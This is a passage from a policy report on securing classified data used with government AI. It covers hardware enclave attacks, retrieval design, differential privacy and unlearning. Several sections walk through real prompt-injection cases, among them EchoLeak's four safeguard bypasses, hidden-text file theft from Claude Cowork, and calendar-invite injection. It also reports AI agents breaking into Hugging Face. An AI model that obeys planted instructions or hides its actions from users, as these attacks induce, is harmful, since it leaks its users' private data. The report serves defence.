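Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps its encryption key inside the chip. Data is readable only within the processor, which encrypts it again before sending it to memory, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware and software running. The data's owner sends the decryption key only after checking this statement. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page lists training private AI models among the technology's existing uses.

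The method suits partners who do not fully trust each other. A company could load its base model and an agency could load its documents, and neither side's administrators could read the other's material during training. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technology as the next step in protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production use. It does not stop authorised users from extracting memorised material by questioning the finished model.

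In 2025, researchers showed that a cheap device could defeat the protection on current server chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, summarise an attack on Intel and AMD processors that use DDR5, the latest type of server memory. The weakness is in the way the chips encrypt memory:

encrypted data = E(key, memory address, data)

Nothing in the encryption formula changes over time, so the same data sent to the same address is encrypted identically each time. An attacker who records the traffic can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear, without learning the key.

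Chuang and colleagues recorded the traffic by putting a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also had to modify the machine's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the module they were watching. The attack therefore needs both physical access and control of the software, but not rare skills or a laboratory.

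Researchers extracted the secret key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to prove it is secure, and with it they could forge those proofs, called attestations. They also passed Nvidia's own security check while running work on its AI chips without any protection.

Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier against older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop such physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix current chips with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for more secure hardware is not realistic.

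A guarded government data centre is much better protected than a rented server in an unknown building. An outsider would have to get past the guards, open a machine and fit the device unnoticed. A repair technician or someone in the supply chain would find this easier. The forged attestations are a subtler problem, because an attacker can extract a key from a machine at home and use it to impersonate a trustworthy server. An agency can prevent this by releasing data only to specific processors that it has listed and knows are in its own building, which is one of the defences Chuang and colleagues suggest.

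Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server chip. An agency that relies on confidential computing therefore also has to track which generation of chips it uses.

### What Mythos did in classified systems

In June 2026, two accounts emerged of how Anthropic's Mythos model had performed against the government's networks. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. The company had tested the model with US intelligence agencies under Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in critical software.

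Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters relayed the story in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* but could not immediately verify it.

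Warner described successful break-ins to nearly everything, while the official confirmed only that Mythos found some flaws. Finding a flaw falls far short of breaking in, because the flaw may be impossible to reach from outside, or another layer of security may block anyone who tries to use it. The official did not rule out that Mythos exploited the flaws later, and Rudd may have told Warner about results that the official left out. Neither reported account makes clear whether Mythos started outside the networks or whether its testers first gave it access, which would change what the result means for a real attack. Until someone releases those details, the official's version is safer to rely on.

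Not everyone thinks Mythos is special. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts saw restricted releases partly as marketing, although most agreed that AI hacking skills had reached a dangerous point. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking the administration to lift a ban on foreign nationals' use of the company's latest models. But if other models can find the same flaws, classified networks are still at risk, because hostile services can use those models too.

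The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Agencies and their contractors may get open models, datasets and software from platforms like this. An intruder with worse intentions could try to copy private files or replace a popular model with a poisoned one.

### Do laboratory partnerships widen the target?

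The US national laboratories are the clearest example of sensitive government work that involves commercial AI. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that every new partner or cloud connection gives intruders another way in. The classified systems for nuclear weapons are on closed networks, but training pipelines, scientific computing clusters and areas where engineers prepare data are often in less restricted environments. An intruder looking for a company's AI secrets could obtain information about nuclear-related capabilities.

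Wentz expects attackers to choose the weakest partner as the laboratories become harder to penetrate. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen API keys and hijacked cloud accounts in this way. Wentz also warns that if ordinary commercial spying appeared to touch systems connected with nuclear weapons, the United States might treat it as preparation for an attack and respond much more forcefully, whatever the value of the stolen files.

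The partnerships have security benefits too. Wentz notes that Sandia National Laboratories is developing AI for threat detection and that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its own supercomputer for national security research. He wants to keep the partnerships but restrict the most sensitive data to the laboratories and verify everyone who joins the American Science Cloud.

For decades, the government has kept nuclear weapon designs on closed networks, behind guards and among cleared staff. A model trained on those designs could sit on the same networks under the same rules. Defenders of the partnerships can reasonably make this argument about a model that never leaves one classified facility. The argument is much weaker for the Science Cloud and the Genesis Mission, which exist partly to share data and models with outside partners.

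The government's record is also mixed. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Wentz warns that closed networks are not immune to cyberattack. Security clearances can fail too. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013.

Applying the old rules to AI companies would be difficult. Thiergart considers US clearance procedures too slow for the industry and strict compartmentalisation too damaging to its productivity, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. An agency could have uncleared engineers write and debug the training software outside the enclave, using made-up documents, and have cleared staff run it on the real ones. But if a run failed because of something in the real data, the engineers who best understood the software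 could not look at that data.

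## Is it safer to let a model look data up than to train on it?

Retrieval keeps an agency's secrets out of the model's weights, so a thief who copies the weights gets only a commercial model. The agency still has to protect the documents, the search index and the retrieval software. It also faces a new risk that an attacker could plant instructions in a document the model will read.

### From question to answer

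German gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks an assistant for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. A well-designed system would handle the question in five steps:

1. The analyst logs in, and the system looks up their clearance, compartments and current assignment.
2. Ordinary software, not the model, works out which documents the analyst may open and excludes the rest.
3. The software picks the passages closest in meaning to the question (perhaps ten) from the permitted documents.
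4. The software sends those passages to the model with the question.
5. The model writes an answer that cites the passages, and the system logs what it supplied and to whom.

The software should check the analyst's permissions before it searches. If it searched the whole archive and then removed the passages the analyst isn't cleared to see, it might discard eight of the ten closest matches. The analyst would get a poor answer, and the gap could reveal that a compartment on the subject exists.

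A language model is a poor choice for the permission check. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that used language models to enforce access by job role and was 85% accurate on test data. Conventional permission software can fail too, but an administrator can trace the failure to a setting or line of code and correct it.

*AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI in companies, recommends logging each question, the user's identity, the version of every source, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting it. With such a log, an agency that discovered a spy could list every report the assistant had shown that person. A trained model's logs would show the spy's questions and the model's answers, but not which training documents had influenced those answers.

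Retrieval also makes it easier to remove data and catch errors. If an official raises a report's classification, the agency can remove the report from the index so that later searches won't find it, although copies may remain in backups and saved conversations. The analyst can open a cited report to see whether the ship count dates from this week or last year. The model may still misread the report, but the analyst can check the answer against it.

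### The suppliers' case

Companies that sell retrieval systems to the government present them as the answer to Emily Harding's Catch-22 over how much data to give a model. With retrieval, an agency can let the model search a large archive while limiting each user to a small part of it. The agency can also change an analyst's access when the analyst changes assignments.

These companies have a lot of money at stake. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, estimated the market for such infrastructure at about $2 billion. According to German, 14,000 teams in 27 agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, which BigBear.ai bought for $250 million. In April 2026, the Pentagon's own GenAI.mil could not search secure databases outside the platform, which left that work to suppliers like these.

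Harding works for a research institute, and she describes the dilemma without endorsing any product. The suppliers' main argument is sound whoever makes it, because a model can't reveal a document it has never been given. But a buyer still has to test whether a particular product checks permissions correctly.

### Indexes, permissions and model hosts

A search index stores passages as lists of numbers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work by Morris and colleagues, who turned such lists back into most of the original text. The numbers also have to be unencrypted for the search to work, and early versions of several index databases had no login. An agency therefore has to protect an index as strictly as the documents it was built from.

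A stolen index could be worse than a stolen model, because the index can yield most of the archive, while the weights contain fragments of the training data. An agency that put 20 compartments into one index would also give a thief one target instead of many. The agency can avoid this by keeping a separate index for each compartment and searching only those the analyst may use. Combining search results is much easier than combining adapters, which lost much of their knowledge when researchers merged them.

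Retrieval software enforces existing permissions even when they are wrong. A personnel file that an administrator left open to a whole department may have gone unread for years because nobody knew where to look. A search by meaning can show it to someone who wasn't looking for it.

Labels can fail as well. In January 2026, customers noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, was processing confidential messages that their policies excluded. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the failure, which involved no attacker, to a coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The messages were in users' own folders, which limited the harm, and Microsoft has since deployed a fix, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails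 to Copilot*.

An authorised user can also copy documents in bulk by asking the model to repeat what it has just read. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, tested six such attacks on retrieval systems built with 14 different models. They found that the result was roughly the product of two numbers:

share copied ≈ share retrieved × chance that the model repeats it

On a collection of Enron emails, one attack on a system using GPT-5.1 retrieved 85.7% of the maximum that 200 questions could have reached, and 99% of the questions produced a leak, for a measured combined rate of 83.2%. The same attack copied 88.3% from a system using Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% from one using DeepSeek-V3, though a different attack copied 64.4% from the DeepSeek system. Models that followed instructions better generally leaked more, so an agency may increase this risk when it upgrades its model.

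For most agencies, the permission check limits the damage, because the user could have opened those documents anyway. Bulk copying matters more when a service is supposed to show users summaries but not the original documents. A cap on questions and an alert for unusual searches would slow down a disloyal employee.

The agency also has to trust whoever runs the model, because the retrieved passages are sent to them with every question. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to commercial AI services. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, secrets sent to at least three providers turned up in attempts to break into the researchers' test systems. A setting meant to stop providers from keeping data did not always work. An agency can avoid these services by running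 the model inside its own secure enclave.

### How one email could empty a mailbox

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. It cannot reliably treat the passages only as information.

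Planting a document for retrieval can take much less effort than poisoning a training set. Attackers needed about 250 documents in the experiments on gibberish backdoors. One document may be enough for an injection if the search finds it. But an agency that discovers the document can delete it and end the attack.

Permission checks do not stop this. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a low-classification document. A highly cleared user is allowed to read that document, so the software passes it to the model along with the secret ones.

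Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the danger in January 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of an AI product in real use. The attacker needed only to send an employee an email and wait for the employee to ask Copilot a related question. The attack then had to get past four safeguards:

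- Microsoft's filter looked for instructions addressed to the AI. The email read like an ordinary request to a person, so the filter let it through.
- Copilot's software removed outside links from answers. It missed a less common way of writing them, which let Copilot put confidential text into a web address.
- A link would normally need a click. The attackers made it the address of an image, which the employee's program loaded automatically.
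- The program refused to load images from unknown sites. The attackers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and that service passed it to their server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot had used only files the employee was entitled to open. The failure was that a stranger's email could influence what Copilot did with those files. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers say an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

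Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

### The same pattern in 2026

Security researchers found similar weaknesses in products from several companies in 2026. In January, Miggo Security showed that a calendar invitation could contain instructions for Google's Gemini. When the recipient later asked about their schedule, Gemini copied a summary of their private meetings into a new event. In many companies' set-ups, the attacker could read that event (The Hacker News, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, 2026).

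That month, the security company PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, by hiding instructions in a document in 1-point white text. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the agent then uploaded the largest file it could access to the attacker's Anthropic account.

In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on Copilot, on the version that searches company data. The attacker put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in an image address, and the browser loaded the image before Microsoft's safeguard took effect. Varonis sells data security and gains from publicity about such flaws, but Microsoft also rated this one critical, as The Next Web reported. Google and Microsoft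 have fixed the flaws in Gemini and Copilot.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes the underlying pattern as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out (Willison, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025).

| Attack | Private data | Attacker's text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
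| EchoLeak | Email and files | Email | Image request through Teams |
| Gemini | Meetings | Calendar invitation | Event the attacker could read |
| Claude Cowork | Folder of files | Hidden text in a document | Upload to the attacker's account |
| SearchLeak | Email, calendar and files | Link | Image request through Bing |

Agents make this combination more common. A chatbot that only writes answers can send data out only by an unintended route, such as a program that loads images automatically. An agent may be designed to use email, file transfer and a web browser. It can also search many files in turn, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the secret is.

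### Breaking the chain

Removing any one of the three elements would have stopped EchoLeak. If Copilot had read outside email but no internal files, the attacker would have got back little more than their own message. If it had read only documents written by staff, an outsider could not have given it instructions. If it had been unable to send data out, the confidential text would have appeared only on the screen of an employee who already had access to it.

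An agency could divide the work between two agents. One would read foreign websites without access to secrets, and the other would read secret reports without access to the web. The second agent must not read free-text summaries from the first, because they could contain malicious instructions from the websites. Ordinary software could instead pass on a few fixed fields, such as a date, a port and a number of ships.

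It is hard to block every way data can leave a connected network. In three of the four cases, the attackers used addresses belonging to Microsoft or Anthropic that the systems already allowed. Check Point Research found a way to get data out of ChatGPT through domain lookups, the requests computers make to find a website. OpenAI fixed that flaw in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

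A classified network with no route to the internet would have blocked the image requests. But the Gemini attack did not need an outside server. An agent on a closed network could likewise copy a top secret report into a calendar or shared folder that people with lower clearances can read. The old rule against writing information to a lower classification level would prevent this if ordinary software applied it to everything the agent writes.

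Blocking the model from sending data out prevents theft, but a planted document could still deceive the analyst. It could instruct the model to leave a certain unit out of its summaries, and the analyst might never notice.

### An internal tool in the Binance theft

Attackers can also abuse an AI tool after breaking into an employee's computer. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies involvement.

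The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's first report. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program, which exposed details of the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and sent another employee a coding assignment that infected their work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. One device had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

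Binance called this "compromised internal AI tooling" in a statement quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The company did not say what the tool was or how the attackers used it (Head Topics, *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*). The theft is therefore evidence that attackers will exploit internal AI tools, but not that these attackers used prompt injection.

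Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the new element in the Binance hack and says the other steps did not require language models. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* lists "overly broad deployment permissions" among the weaknesses he identified. A government agency could have the same problem if an assistant can reach machines that its user can't, because anyone who took over the user's computer could use the assistant's wider access. The assistant should therefore never have more permissions than the person using it.

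### Retrieval and fine-tuning compared

Most experiments on questions about particular documents favour retrieval over fine-tuning. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on car manuals and internal quality reports from BMW. It tested two OpenAI models and two of Meta's open Llama models, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. On the manuals, an open model with retrieval was about as accurate as GPT-4o with retrieval, which is encouraging for an agency that wants to run an open model in its own enclave. The models are now old, so the size of retrieval's advantage may have changed.

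The researchers also estimated the full cost of a useful answer. If a user checks each answer once and does the work by hand whenever the answer is wrong, their formula reduces to

cost = G + V + (1 − S) × H

where G is the cost of running the model, V the cost of checking the answer, S the share of correct answers and H the cost of doing the work by hand. They set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

Their figures imply that fine-tuning GPT-4o on the manuals and hosting it for a week would cost about $300, while indexing the manuals would cost about two cents. The fine-tuned model would be cheaper per question, at about 0.12 cents against 0.46 cents, because it would not have to read retrieved passages. But it would have to answer roughly 88,000 questions a week to make up the difference. Accuracy matters much more than either cost per question. Ten extra wrong answers in 100 would add $10 of human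 work, while answering all 100 with retrieval would cost 46 cents. Prices inside a classified data centre would differ, but an analyst's time would probably still cost more than the computing.

Fine-tuning did better than retrieval in a different kind of test. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a small model with 4 billion weights on questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. A version already fine-tuned on medicine significantly outperformed the general model with retrieval from textbooks, and retrieval did not significantly help either version. Exam questions often require a diagnosis from a description of a patient, and a textbook passage may not help a small model with that reasoning.

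| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually better for facts in particular documents | Can be better for specialised skills |
| Leakage | Limited by the user's permissions unless those fail | Any user may extract what the model memorised |
| Revocation | Delete the document and its copies | Retrain without the document |
| Cost | Low to set up, higher per question | Higher to set up, lower per question |

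An agency that has already trained a model on secrets can't make it safe by adding retrieval. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) held ten-turn conversations with three older open models trained on the Enron emails. Retrieval reduced leaks by 74–83% when the system erased the conversation after every turn, but by only 26–38% when it kept the full history. Zeng and colleagues had earlier found a larger reduction, from 245 extracted private email addresses to 2, when they added unrelated Wikipedia passages, but they asked only one question at a time.

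Random passages produced much of the same reduction, so the protection came largely from filling the prompt with other text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also found that memorised items could still be extracted when retrieval was used, and that retrieval exposed some items that were not extracted from the model alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that controls on retrieval and defences against memorisation address different leaks, and neither can replace the other.

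### Where lookup is not enough

Retrieval suits questions whose answers are written down, such as who captains a ship or when an inspection took place. These facts also do the most damage when a model memorises them, so agencies have little reason to train on them.

Lookup cannot replace training when the model needs a skill that its base version lacks, such as interpreting an unfamiliar type of radar image. A fraud-detection model may have to learn a faint pattern from millions of tax returns, far more than it could read at once. The same applies to the Genesis Mission's scientific models. A drone that has lost contact with its base cannot search an archive stored there, and if it carried its own copy, the enemy could capture that copy.

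An agency can often teach a model a skill through training and have it look up the sensitive facts. For example, it could train a model on radar images after removing place names and details of how the agency obtained them. The model could then look up the location of a particular image for an analyst with permission to see it. This works less well when the skill is secret. If a model learns to find submarines with a classified sensor, anyone who can query the model can work out which submarines the sensor misses.

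## How much protection do private training, filtering and unlearning give?

An agency that trains a model on sensitive data can limit what the model retains. Before training, it can remove or mask sensitive items, delete duplicates, or replace the real documents with synthetic ones. During training, it can use differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the model. If a problem appears afterwards, it can try to remove the sensitive information from the model, which is called unlearning.

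### Removing and masking sensitive items

A model cannot memorise text it never processed, so the simplest protection is to leave sensitive material out of the training data. An agency can drop whole documents (filtering) or hide parts of them (masking), for example by replacing every name with "PERSON".

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". This flagged about 8% of the main dataset. In one version, they removed every flagged document. In another, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing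 as training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, but the models substantially resisted this. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training in a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use the dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness for developers who release a model to the public, but it can be an advantage for an agency, because a model trained without source names can still work with a name that retrieval software supplies to an authorised analyst.

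Filtering is harder when sensitive items are scattered among useful ones. A developer can easily spare 8% of the web, but an agency that removed every report mentioning a human source would lose much of what it wanted the model to learn. It would probably mask the names instead, and masking software makes mistakes. If the software catches 99% of names, a dataset with 1 million mentions will still contain 10,000. If one source appears in ten reports and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one mention survives is

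1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

Real errors tend to cluster. Software that doesn't recognise an unusual spelling of a name may miss it in all ten reports.

Even if every name is masked, other details can identify a person. Few people could be "PERSON, the minister's driver since 2019". In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) say that simple anonymisation gives too little protection, citing three studies from 2024. The agency could also mask jobs, dates and places, but each of these removes information an analyst might want the model to learn.

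### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worthwhile, because models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears only once in the training data. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes and near-copies by measuring how many phrases two documents share.

Deduplication removes repeated text but not repeated facts. A cable, a daily summary and a country assessment can all describe the same source in different words, and software that compares phrases will keep all three. Software that compares meanings could find them, but deleting the summary and the assessment would remove examples an agency needs to train a model that can write such documents. Training on the same data several times also undoes some of the benefit of deduplication.

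### Training on synthetic reports

An agency can train a generator model on its real reports, have it write artificial reports about invented people and events, and train the final model only on the artificial reports. However, the generator can copy a real name into an artificial report, and the final model may then memorise it.

Differential privacy offers a way around this. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that further processing of a private model's output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. So if the agency trains the generator with differential privacy, the synthetic reports and the final model get the same protection. *DP-RFT* (2026) proposes one method for training such a generator.

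Synthetic reports can teach a model an agency's formats and vocabulary, but they are much less useful for teaching it what the agency knows, since the events in them never happened. Synthetic data can also omit faint patterns found in real records. If a generator fails to reproduce the traces of fraud in real tax returns, a model trained on its output cannot learn to detect them.

### How differential privacy works

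Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for results that break the limit. With δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

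Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that an agency trained its model on a certain report, so the odds are 1 to 99. Under pure differential privacy, nothing the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. With ε = 2, that is about 7.39:

odds after the attack ≤ 7.39 × (1/99) ≈ 0.075

Odds of 0.075 correspond to a probability of about 7%. Unlike the protection from query caps and output filters, this limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, and whether they have stolen the model's weights or can only type questions.

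The standard private training algorithm changes the ordinary update rule as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, which is the change that record would make to the weights.
3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C down to that length, a step called clipping.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to C.
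5. It divides the total by the batch size B and updates the weights.

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

If only one report names a certain source, that report will often have a large gradient, because the model could not have predicted the name. Clipping caps the report's influence, and the noise helps hide whether the report was in the training data. The model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of reports, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. A separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all the updates to give the final ε.

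### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which Sinha and McKenna (2025) described as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion weights, far fewer than the commercial models agencies use. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

The technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from the training data. The team detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some of its training data.

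The loss of ability was large:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design rather than private training.

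Private training also took a lot of computing. Large batches reduce the effect of the added noise, so VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 updates. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through its dataset. Without privacy, roughly the same computing could have trained a model four times larger on a single pass through the data.

Google has since used the method to fine-tune larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, says the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. But the paper's example of private training from scratch is still VaultGemma.

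Most agencies would fine-tune an existing model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not protect the data used to train the base model. This matters little if the base model was trained only on public text, since the agency's secrets enter during fine-tuning. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented private fine-tuning as a way to protect a particular fine-tuning dataset from extraction. The agency would still have to trust the software, and *JAX-Privacy* acknowledges that private training is difficult to implement correctly and to audit.

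### When ten reports contain the same fact

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual training sequences. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

The arithmetic shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Removing ten reports is the same as removing one report ten times over, and each removal can change the odds by a factor of e^ε. With ε = 2 for each report, the factor for all ten is (e²)^10 = e^20, or about 485 million. For an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion that an agency's files contain a certain fact, the limits under pure differential privacy are:

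| Reports containing the fact | Bound on ε | Highest probability the attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.99998% |

If a source appears in ten reports, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and a valuable source is likely to appear in more. The guarantee also weakens for conclusions that a model draws from several records. For the Arctic operation, which was inferred from three unclassified documents, the bound is already 80%. VaultGemma's dataset could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

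These figures are upper limits, and a real attack might achieve far less, but an agency would not have a mathematical guarantee that its sources are protected.

An agency could protect each source by treating all the reports about that source as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend a similar approach, protecting each user instead of each sequence, where developers can clearly match data to people. Intelligence files make this difficult because the agency would have to know that a codename in one report and a job title in another refer to the same person, and many reports mention several people. Protecting a whole source also requires much more noise. By simple division, getting ε = 2 for a source who appears in ten reports means using ε = 0.2 for each report.

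### What the noise does to accuracy

Ramesh and colleagues measured how private fine-tuning affects a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. They then asked it to write articles on some of the same topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-J was correct in 32.9% of its claims about AI products that did not exist when it was first trained. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% with ε = 16 and lowered it to 31.6% with ε = 8. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning added 4 percentage points and the two private versions each added about 1.5. Human reviewers of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims from the private model with ε = 16, although they often disagreed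 with the automatic checker about individual claims.

Even these settings give weak formal guarantees. Under pure differential privacy, ε = 8 would let an attacker go from 1% to 97% certainty about a single record. On the AI topics, the model lost everything it had gained from fine-tuning for little guaranteed protection.

When the private models had failed to learn something, they wrote false statements rather than leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In an intelligence summary, such a model could name an innocent person in place of the one whose name it had failed to learn.

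In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the training data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times overall. A fact repeated many times can therefore remain safe in practice even when the guarantee has become meaningless. But it remains safe because the model hasn't learned it, so the training has failed if an agency wanted the model to know such facts.

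The trade-off between privacy and performance is better when the agency wants the model to learn a skill. A model can learn the same pattern from thousands of radar images without relying much on any one of them. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning did no significant damage to GPT-J's existing knowledge. A privately trained model could keep much of the benefit of training if it looks up facts when it needs them.

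Private training is harder with small datasets because the noise is divided by the batch size. With the same noise setting, a batch of 500 reports gets 1,000 times as much noise per report as a batch of 500,000. The most tightly held compartments tend to have the fewest reports, so the problem would be worst there.

Experts convened by GAO, Congress's audit office, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said one challenge agencies face in protecting privacy is that changing or removing data may reduce performance.

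### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning is for material that should not have been in the training data, or that an agency later has to withdraw. The surest method, called exact unlearning, is to train the model again without it. Because this is expensive for large models, researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing weights. Many of them train the model to minimise

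L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget penalises the model for reproducing the withdrawn material. L_retain is the model's prediction error on material it should keep, and α sets the balance between the two. Without L_retain, the model may lose much of its general ability along with the withdrawn material.

Most approximate unlearning methods make very small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that rounding the weights, which developers often do to compress a model so that it runs on smaller machines, can reverse these changes. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

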